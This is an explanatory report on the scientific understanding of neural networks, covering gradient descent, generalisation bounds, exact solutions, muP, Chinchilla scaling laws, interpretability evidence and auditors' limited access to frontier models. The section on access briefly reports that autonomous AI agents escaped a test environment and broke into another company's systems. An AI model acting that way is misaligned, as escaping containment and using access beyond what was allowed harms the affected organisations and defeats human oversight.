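# How well science understands AI systems, and what government-commissioned reviews say about the gaps

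## What it means to understand an AI system

Most AI systems in wide use, from chatbots to image generators and coding agents, run on neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Engineers write a program to find these numbers rather than choosing them themselves. During training, the program adjusts the numbers repeatedly until the network's output fits a large collection of examples. This method, called deep learning, lets people build a system that translates, writes software or proves theorems without knowing how it reaches its answers. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Researchers have worked on this gap for decades, and governments have asked panels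 of experts to report on it. How large the gap looks depends on what one counts as understanding.

### One neuron and one step of training

The basic unit of a network is the artificial neuron, an idea borrowed loosely from biology. It takes in numbers, multiplies each by a parameter (also called a weight), adds up the products and passes the total through a simple fixed function. One common function turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The output is the neuron's activation. After training, the parameters stay fixed, but the activations change with each new input.

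Take a neuron with two inputs, x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, and starting weights w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 0.4. (Real neurons usually add a constant too, which this example leaves out.) Its activation is

0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.4

Suppose the right answer for this example is 2. A loss function turns the size of the mistake into a single number. With squared error, the loss here is (1.4 − 2)² = 0.36. Training searches for weights that make the loss small across all the examples.

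The usual search method is gradient descent. For each weight, calculus gives the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes, and the list of these rates is the gradient. With squared error the rate is 2 × (output − target) × input, so it comes to 2 × (−0.6) × 2 = −2.4 for w₁ and 2 × (−0.6) × 1 = −1.2 for w₂. Both are negative, so raising either weight lowers the loss. Gradient descent moves every weight a short way against its rate. With a step size, or learning rate, of 0.05:

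w₁ = 0.5 − 0.05 × (−2.4) = 0.62

w₂ = 0.4 − 0.05 × (−1.2) = 0.46

The neuron now gives 0.62 × 2 + 0.46 × 1 = 1.70, and the loss has dropped from 0.36 to 0.09. The starting point, the example, the loss and the step size determined the first weight's value of 0.62, without anyone deciding that it was a good value.

A network arranges neurons in layers, with the activations of one layer serving as the inputs to the next. Backpropagation computes the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, working from the last layer back to the first. The update has the same form however many parameters there are. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) write it as θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where θ(t) is all the parameters at step t, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the learning rate.

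Language models are first trained to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69. Developers train the network this way on enormous amounts of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Developers then refine the model with chosen examples and rewards for good answers. Many recent models also write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before the final answer.

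### Three questions in one complaint

People who say that nobody knows how AI works may have any of three questions in mind.

Understanding an AI system can mean answering three different questions. The first is why training works at all, which is a question about networks in general. Gradient descent lowers the loss on the training examples, and a network with billions of parameters could in principle do that by memorising them. Yet trained networks often do well on examples outside the training data, which researchers call generalisation. The second question is what steps a particular network, with its finished set of weights, takes to get from a photograph to the word "cat". The third, which users and regulators mostly care about, is how the system will behave in a situation nobody has tried.

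Answering one of these questions can leave the others open. Simon and colleagues want a theory of training that describes coarse aggregate statistics and average cases. Such a theory might predict a network's error rate to two decimal places without identifying the steps the network uses to tell cats from dogs. Conversely, we fully understand the neuron described above, but that knowledge does not explain why billions of such units generalise when trained together.

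Systems can also behave the same way on a test while computing different things. The same neuron, with its trained weights (0.62, 0.46), gives 1.70 on the input (2, 1), and so do neurons with weights (0.85, 0) and (0, 1.70). All three agree on every input whose first number is twice the second, such as (4, 2), so no test made only of such inputs could distinguish them. On (1, 2), however, they give 1.54, 0.85 and 3.40. Barez and colleagues make the same point about full-sized models, noting that two can match on every test while one relies on robust features of the input and the other on a brittle shortcut. Good test results are informative about situations that resemble the test, but how close the resemblance must be is usually unknown.

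Knowing the computation is enough to determine the behaviour of a single neuron, but it helps less with a large network. An analyst may find a real pathway and miss others that contribute to the same output. Most current methods for tracing computations also account for only a single token, while an AI agent's behaviour unfolds over thousands. Anyone who has the weights can run the network on a given input and see what happens, but it is hard to draw reliable conclusions about inputs that nobody has tried.

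### Describing, predicting, explaining, controlling

The word "understand" also covers several achievements, the easiest of which is description. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, pointed out that researchers already have a complete description of any network they train, since they have all its weights and elementary operations. But researchers still could not explain how a network that plays the board game Go picks one move over another. Lillicrap and Kording thought the description needed to be compact. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, yet a player can avoid ever losing by following three rules. Nobody has found a comparably short list for Go, although people have long been writing instruction books for it.

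A complete description of a system may not be enough to understand it, as an experiment on a computer chip shows. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to the processor of an early games console. Engineers understand this chip completely, and a simulator gives the state of each of its 3,510 transistors and the voltage on every wire. The experiment disabled transistors one at a time and checked whether three games would still start. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, so a careless reader of the data might conclude that certain transistors were specific to Donkey Kong, one of the three. That explanation would be wrong even though the effect was real, because the transistors carry out simple operations such as addition, which one game happens to need at a point where another does not.

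Prediction requires less understanding than explanation. Babylonian astronomers forecast eclipses from tables of past ones, with no theory of orbits. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for deep scientific understanding, and most researchers in the field seem to work on that assumption. An explanation has to account for how and why something happens, and with neural networks it is often unclear where to look for the cause. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the possible causes of any given behaviour: individual neurons, interactions between layers, the optimisation process, the training data, or some mixture of these.

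Control is the separate ability to deliberately change what a system does. Training provides control without explanation. A clerk with a calculator could have carried out the update step above, which pushed the neuron's output towards 2, without knowing what the neuron was for. Explanation does not guarantee control either. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers may find a mechanism, confirm by experiment that it matters, and still fail to steer the behaviour reliably, partly because other components can take over the function of the one they altered.

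### Complexity and secrecy

Simon and colleagues see hardly anything hidden in neural networks, despite their reputation as black boxes. People specify the arrangement of the neurons, the loss and the update rule, and they assemble the data. Researchers can record every weight, activation, gradient and loss value at every training step, which is far more than anyone can record from a living brain. Simon and colleagues think networks are hard to understand because they are complex. A huge number of quantities interact nonlinearly, and although anyone with the data can read any training example, nobody has a simple characterisation of the data as a whole.

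The two camps differ more in mood than in substance about how serious a problem the complexity is. Simon and colleagues take encouragement from physics, which describes a gas by summary quantities without following every particle. Lillicrap and Kording were wary of that comparison when people applied it to brains, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and brain cells are not. They also doubted that a network with broad abilities has a short description, since most of what it contains comes from a world full of arbitrary facts, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. But their doubt is about describing what a trained network computes, while Simon and colleagues are mainly hopeful about the laws of training, so one can hold both views. Lillicrap and Kording thought the rules of learning much easier to grasp than the results, and they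 left open that a trained network might one day be understood too.

All this assumes that the researcher has access to the network, which most researchers lack for the leading commercial models. *How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity: deliberate corporate or state secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the scale and character of machine learning. The Royal Society's *Explainable AI* (2019) notes that people use "black box" both for models too complicated for experts to understand and for proprietary models closed to their users. Publishing a model's weights would end the secrecy about them but would not make the model less complex.

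Developers keep much about their models secret. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often get black-box access, which means they can send the model questions and read its output, sometimes with the chain of thought, but cannot examine weights, activations or gradients. They tend to have days rather than weeks to do the work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes outside access as being at the developer's discretion. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores 13 developers on 100 indicators, Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. DeepSeek and Alibaba release their models' weights but still scored only 32 and 26 out of 100.

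Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite trade secrets and privacy as companies' reasons for withholding access, and add that outsiders can use even ordinary query access to extract training data or copy a model's abilities. In late November 2026 they called the dispute over access unresolved. They report that after autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, only three researchers investigated from outside. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days on seven questions agreed beforehand, and could not query the main model involved. For their own experiments, Goyal and colleagues used four openly available language models and about 3,000 small networks they had trained themselves. Much academic work on models' internals has to rely on models like these,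 and it remains uncertain how well the results carry over to the largest commercial systems.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Mathematical theory mainly addresses why training succeeds. A theorem holds for every network that meets its assumptions, so its relevance to real networks depends on whether they meet those assumptions or come close enough. Simon and colleagues see five lines of evidence that a theory is emerging. Researchers also study training empirically by training many networks, recording the results and fitting a formula, such as a scaling law, which estimates a model's error from its size, data or computing power. A good fit supports predictions within the range measured. Predictions beyond that range are uncertain, and the formula does not necessarily explain the results.

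Interpretability researchers experiment on trained networks to learn what a particular network computes. Their work is called mechanistic interpretability when it studies the internal computation itself. The strength of the evidence varies greatly with the method. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to read a property from the activations, can show that the information is present, but the network may not use it. Changing an activation and seeing the output change is stronger evidence because it shows that the activation matters, but this is still not an explanation, as the Donkey Kong transistor shows. The experiments therefore need checks, which can reveal that a method gives unstable answers or that it fails on a system whose workings are already known. Jonas and Kording proposed using their chip for the second kind of check.

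The easiest evidence to gather about models is what they write and do, and it is often the only kind available to outsiders. An evaluation, in which testers set a model tasks and score the results, can prove that the model has an ability but not that it lacks one, since a different prompt might have brought the ability out. Chains of thought seem to show the reasoning itself, but they do so only to the extent that they are faithful, meaning that the written steps reflect the process that produced the answer.

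### What counts as a government-commissioned review

In this report, a government-commissioned review is an assessment by experts that a government or an intergovernmental body has requested. Parliamentary inquiries, such as the House of Lords committee inquiry whose 2018 report called for "intelligible" AI, do not count because legislators do the assessing. The definition also excludes governments' own policy papers, and briefings that scientific academies publish on their own initiative.

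The *International AI Safety Report* is the clearest current case. The UK government commissioned it, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release carried by AAP. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and the draft's reviewers included companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had full discretion over the content and make no specific policy recommendations. Their task was to synthesise existing research, so a reader can check each statement about what science does not understand against the studies behind it, and ask which of the three questions it addresses.

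## Mathematical theory of why training works

Networks large enough to memorise their training examples usually do well on new ones too. Theorists call this the generalisation puzzle because the existing statistical theory of learning from examples gave no reason to expect it.

### What classical theory guarantees

Statistical learning theory assumes that training examples and future examples are independent draws from the same source. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates the theory with a shopper who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a mango is good. The simplest classifiers are straight lines on a chart of colour against softness, with the good mangoes on one side. The shopper can measure a line's training error by counting how many of the mangoes already tasted fall on the wrong side. But the shopper wants a low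 true error, which is the error over all the mangoes the market might sell. The difference between the two errors is the generalisation gap.

How large the gap can be depends on how flexible the candidate classifiers are. Straight lines can split three points into good and bad in all eight possible ways, provided the points are not in a row, but no set of four points can be split in every possible way. So if a line fits fifty mangoes, the pattern is probably real, because no line fits most of the ways of labelling fifty mangoes. A sufficiently wiggly curve can fit any labelling of them, so its fit is not evidence of a real pattern. The usual measure of flexibility is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way, which is three for straight lines. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that enough examples guarantee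 a small gap, whatever their source, if and only if the VC dimension is finite.

A rough calculation shows what happens when the classifiers are neural networks. If a learner picks one classifier from a list of N after seeing n examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √[(ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

For a small image network with 1.65 million 32-bit parameters and 50,000 training images, the number of possible networks, N, is 2 to the power of 52.8 million. This makes ln N about 36.6 million and the theorem's square-root term about 19, so the true error can exceed the training error by at most 1,900 percentage points. Theorists call a bound like this vacuous, which *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) defines as a trivial upper limit, such as an error rate above 100%.

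### Networks that fit random labels

An experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) made it hard to believe that gradient descent only ever reaches a small, simple subset of the networks that the parameters allow. If it did, N would be far too large a count, and the classical account might still hold.

In one experiment, researchers replaced every training label in CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as cats and trucks, with a random one, so the labels no longer had any relation to the images. A network with 1,649,402 parameters still reached 100% accuracy on the training images, but only 9.78% on test images, where guessing gives 10%. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 100% on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. Training on random labels took only slightly longer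 and required no change to the learning rates. On ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 categories, a bigger network fitted 95.20% of more than a million random labels.

The two CIFAR-10 runs had the same architecture, algorithm and number of images, so any bound that depends only on those things must be the same for both. To be valid for the random labels, it must allow a gap of about 90 points, far more than the actual gap of about 14 for the true labels. Standard bounds based on VC dimension, Rademacher complexity or uniform stability all have this defect. Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of classifiers can fit random labels, and here it is near its maximum of 1. Uniform stability measures how much the trained model changes when one example changes, and it does not depend on the labels either.

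Engineers also use regularisers, techniques that discourage complicated solutions, for instance by penalising large weights. Zhang and colleagues found that these help but do not account for the result. Switching on two common ones raised test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds that, since optimisation works just as well on random labels, a proof that training converges may reveal nothing about generalisation.

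All of this is consistent with the classical theorems. A learner must have limited flexibility to have a guarantee that covers every possible source of data, as Sterkenburg and colleagues explain, but it can generalise without that guarantee.

### Double descent and benign overfitting

In the classical picture, a set of classifiers that is too simple misses the pattern and one that is too flexible fits the noise, so test error should fall and then rise as flexibility grows, in a U shape. In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues showed that for several kinds of model, test error rises only until the model is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly. It then falls again as the model keeps growing, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They called this double descent. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces it back to work by Opper and others in 1989.

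Knowing which perfect fit the algorithm reaches helps explain the second descent. The single neuron discussed earlier has input (2, 1) and target 2. If both weights start at zero, every update moves them in the direction (2, 1), because each weight changes at a rate proportional to its input. Training ends at (0.8, 0.4). The weights (1, 0) and (0, 2) fit the example equally well, but (0.8, 0.4) has the smallest sum of squares of all the perfect fits. Gradient descent reaches it even though nothing in the procedure explicitly favors small weights. The same happens in general in linear models with more parameters than examples. A larger model has more perfect fits, so the smallest of them can have a still smaller sum of squares.

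A model that fits noisy data perfectly also fits the errors in the data. When such a model still predicts well, researchers call this benign overfitting. Peter Bartlett and colleagues worked out how it can happen in linear regression and some simplified networks. The learned function is the sum of a smooth part, which is useful for prediction, and a spiky part, which fits the noise at the training points and has little effect elsewhere.

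### Bounds that reward compression

Some bounds do distinguish true labels from random ones. Suppose we give each possible network h a weight P(h) before seeing any data, with the weights adding up to no more than 1. The bound above still holds if ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln N. If the weights favour networks that fit into a short computer file, this term is roughly C × ln 2 for a trained network that compresses to C bits. If the CIFAR-10 network compressed to one kilobyte, the penalty would drop from 1,900 percentage points to about 24. A network that has memorised 50,000 random labels cannot compress that far, because the labels alone take up about 20 kilobytes, and that pushes the bound above 100%.

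PAC-Bayes bounds extend this idea from single networks to distributions over networks. Dziugaite and Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a neural network in 2017, and bounds have tightened since. Wilson cites a guarantee that a model with millions of parameters errs on at most 16.6% of CIFAR-10 images, with 95% confidence. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reports a bound of 40.9% for a network on ImageNet. It also notes that good bounds have generally required compressing the model first. A guarantee obtained that way covers the compressed model, not the one people use.

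Wilson thinks these results remove most of the mystery. He uses the example of a polynomial with very many terms and a penalty that grows with the power of the term. When fitted to points along a simple curve, it uses the low powers and predicts well, but when fitted to pure noise, it also uses the high powers and fits every point. A plain polynomial can therefore do what Zhang and colleagues found surprising in networks, and a random-feature linear model also shows double descent. Wilson recommends a very flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions, and he sees no need to rethink generalisation. He does think deep networks are different in some ways, chiefly that they learn their own representation of the data and that one network can be used for many unrelated tasks.

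Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the newer accounts rely on an assumption about simplicity that no theorem justifies. Classical bounds concern the flexibility of a whole set of classifiers, while the newer accounts concern the simplicity of an individual model. That simplicity depends on the encoding, since a model with a short description in one encoding can have a long description in another. A compression bound is valid for any P(h) fixed in advance, but it is tight only if the networks that fit the data have short descriptions in the chosen encoding. They often do, but this is a fact about the world's data, or about how people collect it, and does not follow from the theorem.

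Both sides seem right about different things. Wilson is right that nothing here contradicts known mathematics, and that one can certify a particular trained network after measuring its compressed size. But that measurement comes after training, so it doesn't explain why training produces a compressible network, which is most of the original puzzle. Wilson calls it an open question why larger models have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. He also doubts that gradient descent is responsible, citing experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until the loss was low and got networks that generalised competitively. If he is right, the small-weights account above is only part of the explanation.

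For language models the guarantees are much weaker. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024) reports that early bounds, which treated each document as one example, worked only for models so altered that they wrote poor text. Counting each token as an example gave non-vacuous bounds for models of up to 70 billion parameters. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) tightened the method in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* and tested it on the openly available Pythia models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In their typical case the training loss is about 2 and the bound adds about 1.8, so the guaranteed loss is at most about 3.8. A loss of 2 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 3.8 means about 2%. Guessing among 50,000 tokens would give it 0.002%. The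 guarantee is therefore much better than guessing but far from the model's real performance, and it covers new continuations of the training text rather than entirely new text.

A bound is non-vacuous if it is better than guessing, but it can still guarantee little. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) gives a bound of 14.84 bits per token for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, compared with 15.62 for guessing. That is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of one in 29,000 instead of one in 50,000. When the calibration sample was smaller, the bound was worse than guessing.

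### A network with an exact solution

Bounds limit where training can end up but do not describe how it gets there. For that, theorists look for networks simple enough to solve. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, removed the fixed nonlinear function from each neuron, which leaves a linear network. The smallest two-layer version multiplies its input by a weight a and then by a weight b. For an input of 1 the output is ab. Let the target be s and the loss L = (s − ab)²/2. The rates at which the loss changes are

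∂L/∂a = −b(s − ab)

∂L/∂b = −a(s − ab)

If the steps are very small, gradient descent becomes a smooth motion in which time t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps:

da/dt = b(s − ab)

db/dt = a(s − ab)

Start with a = b. The two equations are mirror images, so the weights stay equal. Write u for the output ab, so that a² = b² = u. By the product rule,

du/dt = a(db/dt) + b(da/dt) = (a² + b²)(s − u) = 2u(s − u)

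Separating the variables and integrating from a starting value u₀ gives

t = (1/2s) ln[u(s − u₀) / (u₀(s − u))]

The network has half learned a pattern when u = s/2, which happens at t = (1/2s) ln[(s − u₀)/u₀]. If u₀ = 0.01, a pattern of strength s = 4 is half learned at t = ln(399)/8 ≈ 0.75, and a pattern of strength s = 1 at t = ln(99)/2 ≈ 2.3. When the strong pattern is half learned, the weak one has reached only about 4% of its final value.

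The order comes from having two layers. A single weight w with the same kind of loss obeys dw/dt = s − w, and starting from zero it reaches half of its target at t = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, whatever the strength s. With two layers, the rate at which each weight changes depends on the size of the other, so the output barely changes while both are tiny and then rises quickly. The loss stays nearly flat and then drops suddenly, a pattern also common in practical networks.

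A bigger linear network has many inputs and outputs, but a standard decomposition splits the correlations between them into separate patterns, each with its own strength s. From suitable starting weights, each pattern follows the equation above independently. Saxe and colleagues compared the formula with simulations on 32 items arranged in a family tree. It roughly matched linear networks that started from small random weights. It also roughly matched a network with nonlinear neurons, though they warned that this match probably depends on the task. The warning matters because a linear network of any depth can only compute what a single layer could. The solution explains the order in which linear networks learn patterns, and gives a reason to look for a similar order in nonlinear networks. Simon and colleagues report that nonlinear networks also often learn simpler functions before more complex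 ones.

### Infinitely wide networks

Another way to simplify a network is to let the number of neurons in each layer grow without limit. Individual neurons then stop mattering, and the population as a whole follows manageable equations. There are two such limits, and networks behave very differently in each.

Whether training is lazy or rich depends on how much each neuron contributes to the output. Suppose the output adds up 10,000 neurons and the answer has to change by 1. If the network divides the sum by 100, the square root of the width, each neuron needs to shift by only 0.01 in the right direction. In an infinitely wide network this shift shrinks to zero, so the output changes while the internal representation stays as it was at random initialization. Researchers call this lazy training. If the network divides by 10,000 instead, each neuron has to shift by 1, so the internal representation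 must change. This is called the rich regime, or feature learning.

Simon and colleagues illustrate the contrast by training a network of 200 neurons to imitate one with three. With a small multiplier on the output, the weights grew and clustered around the three directions that mattered. With a multiplier 300 times larger, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

Lazy training is the better understood of the two. Its equations are those of linear regression with a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, called the neural tangent kernel. Theorists can accurately predict the average test error. But a lazy network does not learn features, so these predictions tend to overstate how much data a real network needs.

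The rich limit has produced the theory's most useful result. Training depends on hyperparameters, settings that people choose, such as the learning rate. The best learning rate for a small model is usually wrong for a large one, and trying out many values on a large model is expensive. Greg Yang and colleagues wrote each setting as a base value times a power of the width, for example η = η₀ × width^c. With c = −1, a network four times as wide would use a quarter of the learning rate. They worked out which exponents let an infinitely wide network keep learning features without its internal values growing without bound. The resulting rules are called the Maximal Update Parameterization, or muP. An engineer can tune the base values on a small model and use them on a large one. In one test on language models of different widths, the best base learning rate fell with width under the standard rules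 but stayed nearly constant under muP.

The mathematics used to justify the rules describes infinitely wide models, while the width of practical models is far smaller than the size of their datasets. The rules are useful only if the best settings stabilise quickly as width grows. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that they do, but the infinite-width theory does not fully explain why.

### Is a theory possible, and does anyone need one?

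Results like these make up much of Simon and colleagues' case for an emerging theory, which they call learning mechanics. Their five lines of evidence are:

- Researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly.
- Limits such as infinite width reveal how larger networks behave.
- Simple formulas fit aggregate measurements, as scaling laws do.
- Theorists can separate hyperparameters from one another and explain some of them, as with muP.
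- Very different systems behave alike. Two image generators with different architectures, for instance, can produce nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

The formulas and shared behaviours on the list are mostly things for a theory to explain, and researchers could have both without understanding either. Simon and colleagues would reply that physics often developed this way, with Kepler's laws coming before Newton's. They also acknowledge that engineers found most training methods by trial and error, and that "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning".

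One objection is that networks are too complex for any theory. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* adds that real data are too noisy to fit clean mathematical assumptions. Like Lillicrap and Kording, it also allows that some of what networks compute may have no short description. Simon and colleagues agree that building up to language models will be slow, and hope for near-term progress from "local theories" of separate parts of training. The success of muP shows that such a theory can be useful even when nobody can solve the whole system. But the models that theorists can solve are mostly linear either in the data or in the parameters, and no general framework covers networks that are linear in neither. Complexity has so far kept theorists from deriving a real network's behaviour from first principles, although they have been able to predict averages.

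A second group of sceptics doubts that a theory is necessary. Methods that scale well keep improving with more data and computing power, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* concedes that this has reduced the need for explanations. The history of the field supports the sceptics if the aim is more capable systems. The paper argues that safety is different, because it requires knowing whether a system will keep to its intended objectives outside its training conditions, and good scores cannot establish that. This is a strong reason to want understanding, but a weaker reason to want learning mechanics in particular, because a theory of average loss would not describe a system's objectives. Simon and colleagues accept that their approach is too low-level to deal with meaning by itself, but hope it will give interpretability a firmer foundation.

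Critics have called deep learning alchemy. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* points out that doctors also use treatments they cannot fully explain, yet nobody calls medicine alchemy. It attributes the difference to the fact that other sciences can usually assign a question to a level, such as the cell or the molecule, while deep learning has no agreed levels. Simon and colleagues accept the label for the way large models are currently trained. The label is hard to dispute while nobody can explain why Adam and Muon, two popular variants of gradient descent, consistently beat the plain version on language models. It is less fair to the choice of learning rates, which researchers have begun to calculate rather than guess.

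### What theory can predict about language models

The most dependable predictions concern how to adjust the settings of a training run. They include the muP rules for width and rules for batch size, the number of examples used in each update. With plain gradient descent on random batches, doubling the batch size and learning rate while halving the number of steps leaves the course of training almost unchanged. For adaptive methods like Adam, theorists have argued that the learning rate should grow with the square root of the batch size.

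Theoretical work also offers a reason why the gap between a model's loss on training text and on new text should stay small as models grow. Finzi and colleagues assume that parameters and data increase together, at about one parameter for every 20 tokens. Under that assumption, larger models' losses vary less from token to token and their weights can be rounded more coarsely, so the upper bound on the gap tightens. Engineers forecast the loss itself from scaling laws fitted to earlier training runs, and no theory can yet reliably calculate the exponents in those laws from the data and the architecture.

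Later stages of training are harder to cover. Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on chosen examples, is close to lazy, in which case the linear theory could apply to it. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (2026) tests its bounds on language models, but only by training a classifier on top of each one to detect hate speech, and the bounds loosen as networks get deeper. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own answers, violates the assumption that examples are independent, because the examples change as the model does. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) extends the bounds to this case, but notes that experimental results conflict on how well such training generalises.

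Nearly all of these predictions are about averages over text that resembles the training data. No robust test can detect when an input differs too much from that data for the averages to apply, and no theory predicts the conditions under which a network will stay reliable. Although a developer can calculate a good learning rate before training a model, there is therefore no way to calculate whether the model will answer an unusual request safely.

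## Regularities measured across training runs

Developers cannot calculate a large network's error from first principles, but they can forecast it with a scaling law, a curve fitted to the errors of smaller networks. The forecast is often accurate enough to plan an expensive training run, although nobody knows why the curve has that shape.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known scaling law comes from DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of computing between a larger model and more text. They trained more than 400 language models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. One of their three methods was to fit the final losses with the formula

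L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the cost of having a finite model, and the third is the cost of training it on finite text.

The team then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these inputs the formula gives

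A/N^α = 406.4 / (7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

B/D^β = 410.7 / (1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters as Chinchilla but was trained on only 300 billion tokens of text, and the formula gives it a loss of 1.99. Both models took about the same amount of computing to train. Chinchilla did score higher on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. It averaged 67.5%, more than seven points above Gopher.

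The formula also implies a best way to divide a computing budget between parameters and tokens. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so 1% more parameters requires about as much extra computation as 1% more tokens. At the best split, either increase lowers the loss by the same amount, which happens when αA/N^α = βB/D^β. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives that if the two exponents are equal, N and D should both grow with the square root of the computing budget, so the best number of tokens per parameter stays constant. With ten times the computing budget, a developer would then make the model about 3.2 times larger and use 3.2 times as much text.

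In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had instead recommended 5.5 times the parameters and only 1.8 times the text. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which developers usually lower during a run. The earlier study used the same learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. This made training on less text look worse than it was and distorted the estimated trade-off between parameters and text.

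### The dispute over the fit

The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have DeepMind's data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of the dots in one of its plots. The published formula fitted these points badly. Their own fit was

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

which gives about 1.97 for Chinchilla. One cause of the error was rounding. DeepMind's fit had β = 0.2849, and shortening it to 0.28 inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up. The DeepMind team confirmed this. Early stopping also explained a suspiciously narrow confidence interval, 0.454 to 0.455, for the exponent that says how fast the best model size grows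 with computing. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

Although the difference in loss is only 0.03, the published and corrected constants imply different ways to divide compute between parameters and training text. At Chinchilla's size, the published constants put αA/N^α at 0.028 and βB/D^β at 0.046, so adding text would have been a better use of compute than adding parameters. The optimum under those constants is about 70 tokens per parameter. With the corrected constants, both quantities are about 0.028, so the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind used was close to optimal. DeepMind's other two methods had also given a ratio of about 20.

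The main recommendation, that parameters and text should grow together, therefore still holds. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the data again and found the original interval more than 40 times too narrow, but reached the same conclusion. The formula is less reliable for predicting the loss itself. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to some runs and tested it on larger ones, and its predictions got worse as the gap in computing between the smaller and larger runs widened. The two sets of constants also differ by 0.13 on E, the loss that no amount of scaling could get below. This is four times the difference between their predictions for Chinchilla, which is much closer to the data.

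### Where the exponents come from

The exponents determine how many more resources further progress requires. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text with β = 0.28, and about 7 times as much with the corrected 0.366. Results for simpler systems had suggested exponents of about one half, which would require 4 times as much text. Simon and colleagues write that researchers still do not know why loss follows power laws or what sets the exponents.

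The most specific proposal derives the data exponent from the text. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, start from the fact that tokens far apart in a text are only weakly related. Suppose the strength of the relation falls with distance n as n^−r. In a sample of P tokens, coincidences create statistical noise of about P^−1/2. A model can learn only from relations that stand out from the noise, so the longest useful distance n* satisfies

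(n*)^−r = P^−1/2, or n* = P^(1/2r)

More context also makes the next token easier to guess. If the remaining uncertainty approaches its floor as n^−u, then a model that can use n* tokens of context has an excess loss proportional to

(n*)^−u = P^(−u/2r)

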